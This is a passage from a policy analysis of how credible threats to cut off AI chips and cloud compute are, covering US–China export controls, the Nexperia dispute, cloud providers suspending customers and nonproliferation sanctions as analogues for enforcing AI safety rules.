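The Dutch government entered a related dispute without restricting any exports. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech, which had been on the Entity List since December 2024. According to court documents, American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to be exempt from the coming affiliates rule. On 30 September, the day after Washington issued that rule, the Dutch economics minister took the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, saying he feared that its technology and production would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended the Chinese chief executive.

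On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the company's products. Most of these were simple components that cost a few cents each, but carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and European carmakers warned of shortages.

China began exempting some shipments in early November, after the truce between Trump and Xi. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order, which had lasted seven weeks, and called this a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in place, and Nexperia's Dutch headquarters remained in dispute with its Chinese factory, to which it had stopped sending the silicon wafers used to make finished chips.

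Retaliation explains this outcome better than lobbying by Nexperia's owner does. Carmakers in countries that had taken no part in the decision suffered most of the immediate damage, so those countries had a strong reason to want a settlement. The Netherlands controls the world's supply of the most advanced lithography machines, but that did not protect it from losing access to some of the cheapest chips. An enforcer that relied on Dutch help to cut off computing power would have to expect similar pressure on the Dutch government.

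### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to an alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a restricted chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia or Thailand. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

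The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly restricts the supply of hardware. Exporters and resellers now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule covers customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary. It also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips are delivered.

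The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so two that each rented 500 H100s to Chinese customers would exceed it. The rule covers far less computing power than the largest models require, since developers train those on tens of thousands of chips or more. It exempts systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites and social media.

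A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. The department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries will be diverted. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers file regular reports. The exemption protects American cloud companies from part of the cost and gives them an advantage over local competitors.

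Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". The department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or additions to the Entity List (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

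The rule denies computing power to Chinese developers, but it coerces data-centre operators and their host governments, which can keep receiving American chips if they drop their Chinese customers or get licences. According to Drezner's model, such threats work best against friendly, dependent countries, and most of the host countries fit that description.

The first reactions are consistent with that. Nanos and colleagues report that Dell and Supermicro told customers in Southeast Asia that they couldn't ship servers already on order, and that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The operators still had nearly three months to apply for licences, but they may have expected refusals, or their lenders may have forced them to sell. Either way, the United States had disrupted their business with little direct loss to itself, which is presumably one reason they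 took the threat seriously.

How much the rule restrains China will depend on enforcement, which has been poor for physical exports. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the value of Taiwanese servers China records importing is 75 times what Taiwan records sending there. Some of this gap has legitimate causes, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A developer that has seen so many chips get through will probably take the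 new threat less seriously, at least until Washington penalises somebody.

### Beijing's threat and its restraint

China responded to the new rule within a day. On 17 November, its commerce ministry said China would "take countermeasures to firmly safeguard its sovereignty, security and development interests" if Washington persisted. The ministry also called for talks and said the measures broke agreements between the two presidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

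Washington did persist, in that the rule took effect two days later. Yet China had an easy way to retaliate and didn't use it. In December 2024 it had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to an earlier round of chip controls. Manufacturers use these materials in products including semiconductors, infrared equipment and ammunition, and China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium. China had suspended the ban as part of the 2025 truce, but only until 27 November 2026. It could have let the suspension lapse without announcing any new restriction, but it extended the suspension on 24 November. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then announced an order for 50 Boeing jets.

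The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives several explanations for this restraint. Xi wanted stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party congress in 2027. He had just hosted Trump in Shenzhen and was due to meet him again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, but could still retaliate. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University argued that Beijing was keeping the dispute over AI separate from the truce and still had "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure went further.

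The ministry did not define persistence or specify a countermeasure, which left it room to delay. A vague threat is less credible because it is easy to abandon, but it lets a government wait for better information. China did not yet know how many licences Washington would grant. Eaton and Engers's model predicts this kind of delay when an enforcer still hopes that the prospect of sanctions will be enough.

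Both governments have also suspended measures that will return on 10 January 2027 unless they act. The gallium suspension now expires that day, as do the truce's other provisions, including lower tariffs and the pause on China's October 2025 rare-earth controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) had already extended the US suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date, a week before the United States announced the rule on remote access. Because the restrictions return by default, as under the snapback provision in the Iran agreement, they should be more credible. But both governments have now postponed them once, and a target could reasonably expect another postponement.

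The truce expires more than five weeks before the 90-day period for data centres ends, so China may have to decide whether to renew it before knowing how strictly the United States will enforce the rule. The United States also expects to finish an investigation into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity by the end of 2026, which could lead to new tariffs and further strain the truce.

### Jensen Huang and a divided administration

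The November rule came out in the middle of a scandal. Huang, the industry's best-known critic of chip controls, had resigned from Nvidia days earlier after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's customers in Singapore. American officials suspect her of spying for China. Beijing calls the allegations smears, and Jensen Huang denies having known that she might be a spy. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal.

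The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) distanced itself from its own rule by stating, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the bureau to issue it. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, a technology news site, that he had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) also reports divisions in the administration over selling advanced chips abroad.

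On the day the bureau announced the rule, Trump said that bringing Huang back to Nvidia wasn't a bad idea (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*). Administration officials worked on his return over the following weekend and gave Nvidia assurances (CBS News, 2026, *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*). On 23 November the board reinstated him, saying that after input from senior officials it did not consider him a national security risk. Trump said publicly that he had persuaded the board.

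There is no evidence that China extended its mineral suspension in return. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing had probably planned the extension earlier but might have announced it ahead of the deadline to send Trump a message. He called Huang's return "a huge victory" for China because it suggested Trump believed in selling technology to China regardless of what other officials wanted. Trump strengthened that impression on 1 December. He played down calls for tighter controls on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200, and suggested he might accept selling them to China once newer chips had made them less important, according to *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026).

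Congress may instead push for tighter controls. Lawmakers from both parties, including Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called for them and objected to Huang's return to Nvidia, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026). Democrats had won the midterm elections and would control Congress from January. *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) reports that analysts expected them to press for stricter limits.

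For Beijing, the chance that the United States will enforce a chip threat depends heavily on who makes the decision, so it has a reason to cultivate whoever seems most willing to sell. "Trump is Xi's best option," the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said of the Shenzhen summit, according to China Money Network. In her view, officials in Beijing blamed the new controls partly on divisions in the administration.

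Division within a government doesn't always make its threats less credible, since some officials may care more about enforcing a rule than the president does. These officials got the rule issued days before a summit at which Trump wanted a friendly atmosphere, which suggests they had some independence. But a president can overrule the Treasury and the National Security Council at any time, so delegation within the executive branch is a weak commitment. An act of Congress would be harder to undo.

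### Weak threats or successful bargaining?

The table summarises the six episodes. Its second column shows how long each measure lasted before the government lifted it, suspended it or agreed to grant licences.

| Measure | Time before relief | Who else bore the cost | What preceded the relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on ZTE, 2018 | 3 months | American component makers | Xi's appeal, then a fine, new managers and monitors |
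| H20 licence requirement, 2025 | 3 months | Nvidia | Rare-earth talks and Huang's lobbying |
| Chip-design software, 2025 | About 5 weeks | Software suppliers | China's promise to speed up rare-earth licences |
| Affiliates rule, 2025 | 6 weeks | Exporters and their customers | China's October rare-earth controls |
| Dutch order on Nexperia, 2025 | 7 weeks | Carmakers | China's export block and partial exemptions |
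| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Still in force in early December | Data centres in Southeast Asia and their lenders | No relief yet |

On one reading, this record shows weak credibility, because the enforcer carried out every threat but soon reversed itself. A target that expected relief within three months would have good reason to refuse a demand and wait, especially if it had stockpiled chips. Peterson's finding that recent retreats make targets less likely to give in suggests that each reversal would also have made the next threat less effective.

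The rival reading is that the restrictions were bargaining positions, meant to be given up in return for something. The ZTE ban fits this reading well, because the United States ended it only after getting a large fine and lasting supervision. The 2025 reversals fit it less well, because the United States mainly recovered access to minerals that China had restricted in response to American measures. The truce was a clear gain compared with early October 2025, but compared with March of that year, before the tariffs and the first rare-earth controls, the United States had given something up to get back part of what it had lost.

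Under the credibility condition, a threat can be believable when a government makes it but not a month later. Suppose a restriction is worth 35 to the enforcer and costs it 20 in lost sales, so it goes ahead. If the target then imposes a mineral embargo that would cost the enforcer another 30, the total cost rises to 50 and the enforcer is better off backing down. If it had predicted the embargo, it could have avoided imposing the restriction. After 2025, both sides can predict such retaliation much more accurately.

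Reversals can also make a coercive threat more effective if they persuade the target that obeying will protect its supply. In the earlier example, a company broke a rule because it put the chance of a cut-off at 0.9 if it disobeyed and 0.6 if it obeyed. A record of making deals might lower these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.2. Since the company would lose 100 from a cut-off, disobeying would then raise its expected loss by 50, more than the 40 it would gain. It would obey, even though it found the threat less believable than before.

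That benefit depends on the reason for the relief. ZTE got its supplies back after meeting a set of demands, so the case gives other companies a reason to comply. When relief follows a mineral embargo or a chief executive's visit to the White House, others learn that retaliation and lobbying work. Most of the 2025 reversals are probably closer to this second kind, although China did make concessions in each.

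The table also exaggerates American weakness because, apart from the newest rule, it includes only measures that governments relaxed. The Netherlands has never allowed exports of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China. The United States has largely kept its October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, with exceptions such as the H200. These controls had cost companies a great deal by 2025, but Washington kept the core of them even under pressure over rare earths. American governments have so far been more persistent in denying China the most advanced technology than in enforcing less central controls.

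### No safety rule behind the threats

None of these measures was tied to an AI safety rule. ZTE had violated trade sanctions and then misled the officials supervising it. The H20 and affiliates measures limited Chinese access to technology, and the Dutch minister worried about losing industrial capacity. The November 2026 rule comes closest, because it deals with the computing power that developers use to train AI models. But according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. The rule doesn't distinguish a careful Chinese developer from a reckless one. Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in May 2026, but the US trade representative said chip controls had not come up.

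No developer has had to choose between obeying a safety rule and losing its chips, so the reversals don't show that a threat to enforce such a rule would fail. The rule might be easier to obey than most of the demands in these disputes, since admitting inspectors to a data centre is closer to what ZTE accepted than to giving up the race for advanced AI. Washington might also care more about a dangerous training run than about a subsidiary of a listed company, and so tolerate more retaliation to secure compliance.

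The Commerce Department made H200 export licences depend on testing the chips and checking who would use them. It could use the same licensing process to add a condition about how developers train and test their models, but this would affect Chinese companies only if Beijing allowed them to import the chips.

The record shows that China can retaliate quickly against a chip cut-off by restricting minerals or cheap components that American and allied factories need. It would probably do so even if the United States had a good safety reason for acting. It already treats new chip controls as breaches of the truce. Unless a future trade agreement made an exception for enforcing safety rules, a cut-off for a violation could bring back rare-earth controls and tariffs unrelated to AI.

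The United States can't easily use the same chips as leverage for several purposes at once. If Washington offers to relax its controls in exchange for magnet exports or soybean purchases, a Chinese developer has less reason to believe that its own conduct will determine whether it gets chips. A threat to cut off chips over safety would be more believable if Washington set aside a supply for that purpose, such as a quota of licensed chips or cloud capacity, and kept it out of trade negotiations.

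## Cloud and AI companies that cut off customers

A cloud or AI company's terms of service let it suspend an account that breaks them, so it can cut off a customer without a licensing system or a trade dispute. Providers routinely suspend accounts over spam and unpaid bills. Cut-offs over more serious conduct are rarer, and the table lists five of the best known. In the last one, the company was carrying out a government order.

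| Cut-off | Main cause | Revenue at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Parler, January 2021 | Company rules, under public pressure | About $300,000 a month | Offline for five weeks, then a new host |
| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Microsoft's reading of EU sanctions | Not public | Service back after eight days |
| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Company rules, after press reports and staff protests | Not public | Unit lost some services and reportedly moved its data |
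| Anthropic and Chinese-owned companies, September 2025 | Company rules | Several hundred million dollars | No relief, some evasion |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government order | Under $2.3 billion | Lifted after 18 days |

### Companies applying their own rules

Parler was a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters. After rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon gave Parler about a day's notice and took it offline on the night of 10 January. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts inciting violence over several weeks and that Parler had no effective way to remove such material. Some Amazon employees had publicly demanded the cut-off, and Apple and Google were dropping Parler's app at the same time. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service, and Parler returned in February with a smaller host. Parler had reportedly been paying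 Amazon about $300,000 a month, less than 0.01% of Amazon's cloud revenue.

Microsoft partly cut off a more important customer. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in Europe. Microsoft employees were already protesting against its work for Israel's military. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the August report.

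Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records and had not looked at the unit's files. It had learned about the surveillance from journalists. A verification regime therefore can't assume that a cloud provider knows what customers are doing on the provider's computers, even when the provider prohibits that use.

Anthropic gave up more revenue than either company is known to have given up. In September 2025 it stopped serving any company more than half owned by firms from countries such as China, wherever it operates. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) gives two main reasons: Chinese law could force such customers to help the intelligence services, and they could use Claude's answers to train competing models. An executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese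 firms* (Semafor, 2025). Anthropic's chief executive later put it at "several hundred million" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Anthropic was earning about $5 billion a year when it made the change, so the loss was probably around a twentieth of its revenue.

That was a sacrifice, although keeping Claude's answers from competitors also helped Anthropic's business. The policy was denial, since a customer could regain access only by changing its owners. Amodei has said that no other frontier developer restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies in this way, which would have made it easier for those customers to switch to another developer. Some apparently kept using Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities.

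A company that imposes rules on a government faces more dangerous retaliation. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to drop the company, to label it a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the restrictions. When Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon applied the label, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

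### Companies acting under the law

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49%. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended the email and messaging accounts of Nayara's staff. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for the services and that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to withhold them. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court had ruled. No authority had told Microsoft to disconnect Nayara in particular, so it had to judge for itself how far EU law reached.

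The American order of 12 June 2026 left Anthropic much less room for interpretation. The Commerce Department told the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own foreign employees, and that Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone to comply. The company presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality.

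The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that could help users carry out cyberattacks. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of what happened next. The White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order only when he refused. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said other companies' models could find the same software weaknesses without a jailbreak. A person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. By Sacks's account, the government carried out a threat after Anthropic defied it, whereas by Anthropic's account, the company had hardly any chance to comply first.

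The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The order led to these safety concessions within 18 days. Anthropic's total revenue over 18 days that quarter was about $2.3 billion, some of it from other models that stayed online. But the order did not enforce a published rule. Anthropic said it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

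### How closing an account differs from banning chips

Unlike a chip ban, closing a cloud account immediately takes away computing power that the developer is already using. The provider can restore it just as quickly, so a mistaken cutoff does less harm and a promise to restore access is easier to keep. Such a cutoff resembles the contingent sanctions in Eaton and Engers's model, which apply only while the target falls short of a threshold. A provider can also withhold only some services, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

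But customers can often move to another provider. Parler needed five weeks to find a new host, and Unit 8200 apparently needed only days. A leading AI developer would find it harder, because few providers have tens of thousands of suitable chips to spare. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would have to spend $3 billion to $5 billion on an emergency move off the computing capacity it rents from SpaceX's xAI division. Given its revenue, Anthropic could probably afford that if another provider had room.

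Other customers may also start to doubt the supplier. After the Fable order, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control, and politicians in several countries called for their countries to have their own AI systems. Their distrust extended to American suppliers in general, so a company that cuts off a customer shares the loss of trust with its competitors.

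To reassure European customers, Microsoft promised in April 2025 to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments. This commitment makes continued service more believable, but it could also delay a justified cut-off.

### Amazon and Anthropic

Cloud enforcement is hardest when a provider would have to cut off a leading AI laboratory that is a major customer and that it partly owns. Amazon is in this position with Anthropic, and Microsoft is in a similar one with OpenAI. Microsoft took a stake of about 27% in OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI committed $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud at the same time, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026).

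Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). That averages $11 billion a year, or about 9% of Amazon's cloud revenue in 2025. Parler's share of Amazon's cloud revenue was roughly a thousand times smaller. Amazon could probably resell much of Anthropic's capacity during a shortage. But Anthropic can end the contract if Amazon doesn't fix a material breach, so Amazon could lose the whole $110 billion if it cut Anthropic off when the contract didn't permit it.

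Amazon's shares in Anthropic are worth more than the contract. A filing projected that after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The Associated Press put Anthropic's value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion, which made Amazon's stake worth about $257 billion. If a cut-off lowered the share price by 10%, Amazon would lose about $26 billion on paper, which is more than Anthropic's minimum payments for two years.

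Cross-ownership therefore means that the more a cut-off harms the target, the more the enforcer loses. In the earlier worked example, following through was worth 35 to the enforcer. If its other losses from a cut-off were 20, it could lose up to 15 more through its stake in the target before following through stopped being worthwhile. With a 14.7% stake, it could credibly threaten to destroy up to 15 ÷ 0.147, or about 102, of the target's value. With a 30% stake, the limit would fall to 50.

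Amazon's shares in Anthropic don't give it another way to make Anthropic comply, such as voting to stop a training run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the voting power on most matters.

Amazon also couldn't stop Anthropic by itself. Anthropic has signed contracts for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure in all, including minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Unless Google and Microsoft joined the cut-off, Anthropic could shift some of its work to them, and they would gain business that Amazon lost.

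The minimum payments also make it more expensive for Anthropic to obey a rule that requires a pause. Anthropic owes them whether or not it uses the capacity, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from October 2026. That is nearly $6 billion a month, some of it for chips that a pause in training might leave idle.

A narrower cut-off, which stopped training but let Anthropic keep serving its customers, would protect more of Amazon's investment and preserve the fees Amazon earns by selling Anthropic's models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, and only $2.4 billion on running models for customers. Anthropic's share price might still fall, because much of the company's value depends on future models.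 Amazon would also have to distinguish training from other work, and Anthropic could try to move training to computers it had rented for serving customers.

If a supplier competes with the laboratory, the laboratory would easily believe its threat to cut off supply, because doing so would hurt a rival, but would find its promise of continued supply hard to trust. The same applies to an enforcer that also pursues denial. PitchBook described xAI as a direct competitor and reported that either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice.

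### What a legal duty changes

Amazon would bear heavy losses from a cut-off, while most of the benefit from stopping a dangerous training run would go to the public. Without a legal duty to act, Amazon might therefore refuse even if the benefit to society far exceeded those losses.

A law that required the cut-off would probably protect Amazon from a breach-of-contract claim. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it end service to comply with the law, though its agreement with Anthropic may differ. If the law applied to every provider, Google and Microsoft couldn't take over the work. That would increase both the harm to Anthropic and Amazon's loss on its Anthropic shares.

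The law would also penalise Amazon for failing to cut Anthropic off. American export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction. A similar penalty for a year of forbidden service to Anthropic would come to about $22 billion, less than the $26 billion Amazon would lose if the shares fell by 10%. Fines alone might therefore not be enough to make Amazon comply. Export law also allows prison sentences and bans on exporting, and a large cloud company would be unlikely to accept those penalties to keep a customer.

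Existing export powers don't clearly cover cutting off a domestic laboratory. The Fable order restricted access by foreign nationals, but an American laboratory training a model in an American data centre may not be exporting anything. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services, according to American Action Forum, but it is meant for foreign adversaries. A duty to cut off a domestic laboratory would probably need a new law.

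With such a law, the laboratory would have less reason to doubt that Amazon would cut it off and more reason to ask whether the government would order the cutoff. The June episode suggests that the government might, at least for a short interruption, since it acted against one of the country's most valuable AI companies within about a day of hearing about the jailbreak.

Amazon was reportedly the source of that warning. Its researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials. One unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback, and Amazon wouldn't discuss the details. If the reports are right, a supplier with billions of dollars invested in a laboratory was willing to pass on evidence against it. A supplier loses much less by reporting a problem than by cutting off service, so a law could require providers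 to report violations and leave the cut-off to the government. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic, and a competitor may exaggerate a flaw. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, proposed a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which could make such reports easier to judge.

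## Inspection regimes whose members had to pay to punish

International inspection regimes usually separate finding a violation from punishing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, can report a violator, but governments decide how to respond and bear the cost. If costly punishment made verification useless, we would expect such regimes to have achieved very little.

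Even when punishment is doubtful, an inspection regime can detect violations, deter some of them, and give other countries time to protect themselves. In the worked example from the bargaining models, the target would gain 30 by breaking the rule and suffer 100 of harm from a cut-off. It put the chance of enforcement at 0.35, so its expected harm was 35 and it obeyed. That assumed the enforcer would notice every violation. If inspectors catch only 60% of violations, the expected harm falls to 21, and the target breaks the rule. But suppose other countries respond to each exposed violation with precautions that reduce the target's gain from 30 to 10. Its expected gain is then 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18, which is less than 21, so the target obeys again, although the enforcer is no more willing to punish than before.

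### South Korea, Taiwan and the countries that never started

By the early 1970s South Korea and Taiwan were working towards nuclear weapons. South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States, which had about 40,000 troops in the country, threatened to withhold finance for a civil reactor and warned that the whole alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Taiwan promised later that year to give up similar work, but continued in secret and did not end its programme until 1988, after a senior scientist defected to the United States.

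Carrying out these threats would have cost the United States reactor sales and weakened allies it wanted to keep strong. The threats still worked, presumably because both governments relied on American protection to survive.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested whether such threats also deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. In the late 1970s Congress made the American threat more credible by passing laws that penalised countries for certain steps towards nuclear weapons. Miller used data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and found that those more dependent on the United States, economically and for their security, became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the laws passed. Miller also compiled a dataset of American sanctions over nuclear programmes and found that sanctions had been ineffective at halting programmes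 already under way.

Sanctions succeeded against running nuclear weapons programmes in only 3 of the 22 cases (14%) in Nicholas Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, according to *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). But Miller, of Brown University, says that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and that only Iran and Iraq, which depended very little on the United States, did so afterwards. If countries had kept starting programmes at the earlier rate, the chance of only two new programmes in the next 20 years would have been well under 1%.

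Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the decline, but something other than sanctions could have caused it. One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970, so a comparison of the years before and after 1976 may pick up some of its effect. Another, Julia Macdonald, notes that the main exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their controls at about the same time as Congress acted. Miller's result holds when the analysis accounts for which countries had joined the NPT. A general change in attitudes should have affected insulated countries as well as dependent ones, so it is also hard to fit to the pattern. However, Miller expects dependent countries to be more sensitive to norms that the United States promotes, so the data can't fully separate fear of sanctions from a wish to be respectable.

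South Korea and Taiwan fit the theory that imposed sanctions work when the target has underestimated the risk of being sanctioned. Both began their nuclear weapons programs before the new laws, when they had little reason to expect punishment.

This is the best statistical evidence that threats can deter countries from starting a programme, even though they usually fail once one is running. It also fits Drezner's prediction that such threats work best on friendly, dependent countries. However, a data-centre operator in Malaysia has much less to fear from losing American chips than South Korea had from losing its main military protector.

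Deterrence also requires a believable promise to leave compliant countries alone. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller says he thinks the United States has damaged that promise, citing three cases. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its government. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was keeping to the 2015 agreement. Miller recommends giving sanctions relief for nuclear restraint without waiting for a country to change its behaviour on other issues.

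### Waivers for Pakistan

An enforcer may waive its sanctions when it comes to need the target's help, as the United States did with Pakistan. In April 1979 President Carter stopped most American aid because Pakistan was secretly building a plant to enrich uranium. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and the United States wanted to send weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. In 1981 Congress let President Reagan waive the sanctions for six years, and the administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid.

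Congress tried to limit this leniency in 1985 with the Pressler Amendment, which made aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying this through 1989, despite growing evidence of how far the programme had advanced. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and the United States cut off aid and held back fighter aircraft that Pakistan had ordered.

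The enforcement cost *C* in the credibility condition rose sharply in December 1979 and fell again in 1989. By then Pakistan had nearly all it needed for a weapon, so compliance would have prevented much less. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Miller's dissertation (2014) treats Pakistan, like Taiwan, as evidence that a credible threat can halt an ongoing programme when a dependent government has underestimated the risk of sanctions, but any halt in Pakistan was partial and temporary.

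The reviewer Andrew Coe makes a related point about rewards. American inducements failed with Pakistan because it expected to receive them whether or not it gave up its programme, which left almost no difference between *p* and *q*.

The Pressler Amendment was meant to limit the president's discretion. It stopped him from excusing a known violation, but he could still decline to find one. A punishment that would also hurt the punisher can therefore corrupt the verification that is supposed to trigger it. The same could happen if the US government had to certify that an AI laboratory was obeying a safety rule while the armed forces depended on that laboratory's models. A regime could reduce this risk by using inspectors who don't answer to the officials a cut-off would hurt, and by publishing what they find.

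Leniency towards friends also gives rivals a reason to be lenient towards theirs. Coe argues that the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to everyone, including their own allies, because each expected that if it made an exception for a friend, the other would arm its own friends in response. If the United States overlooked violations by American AI companies, China would have a similar reason to overlook violations by Chinese ones.

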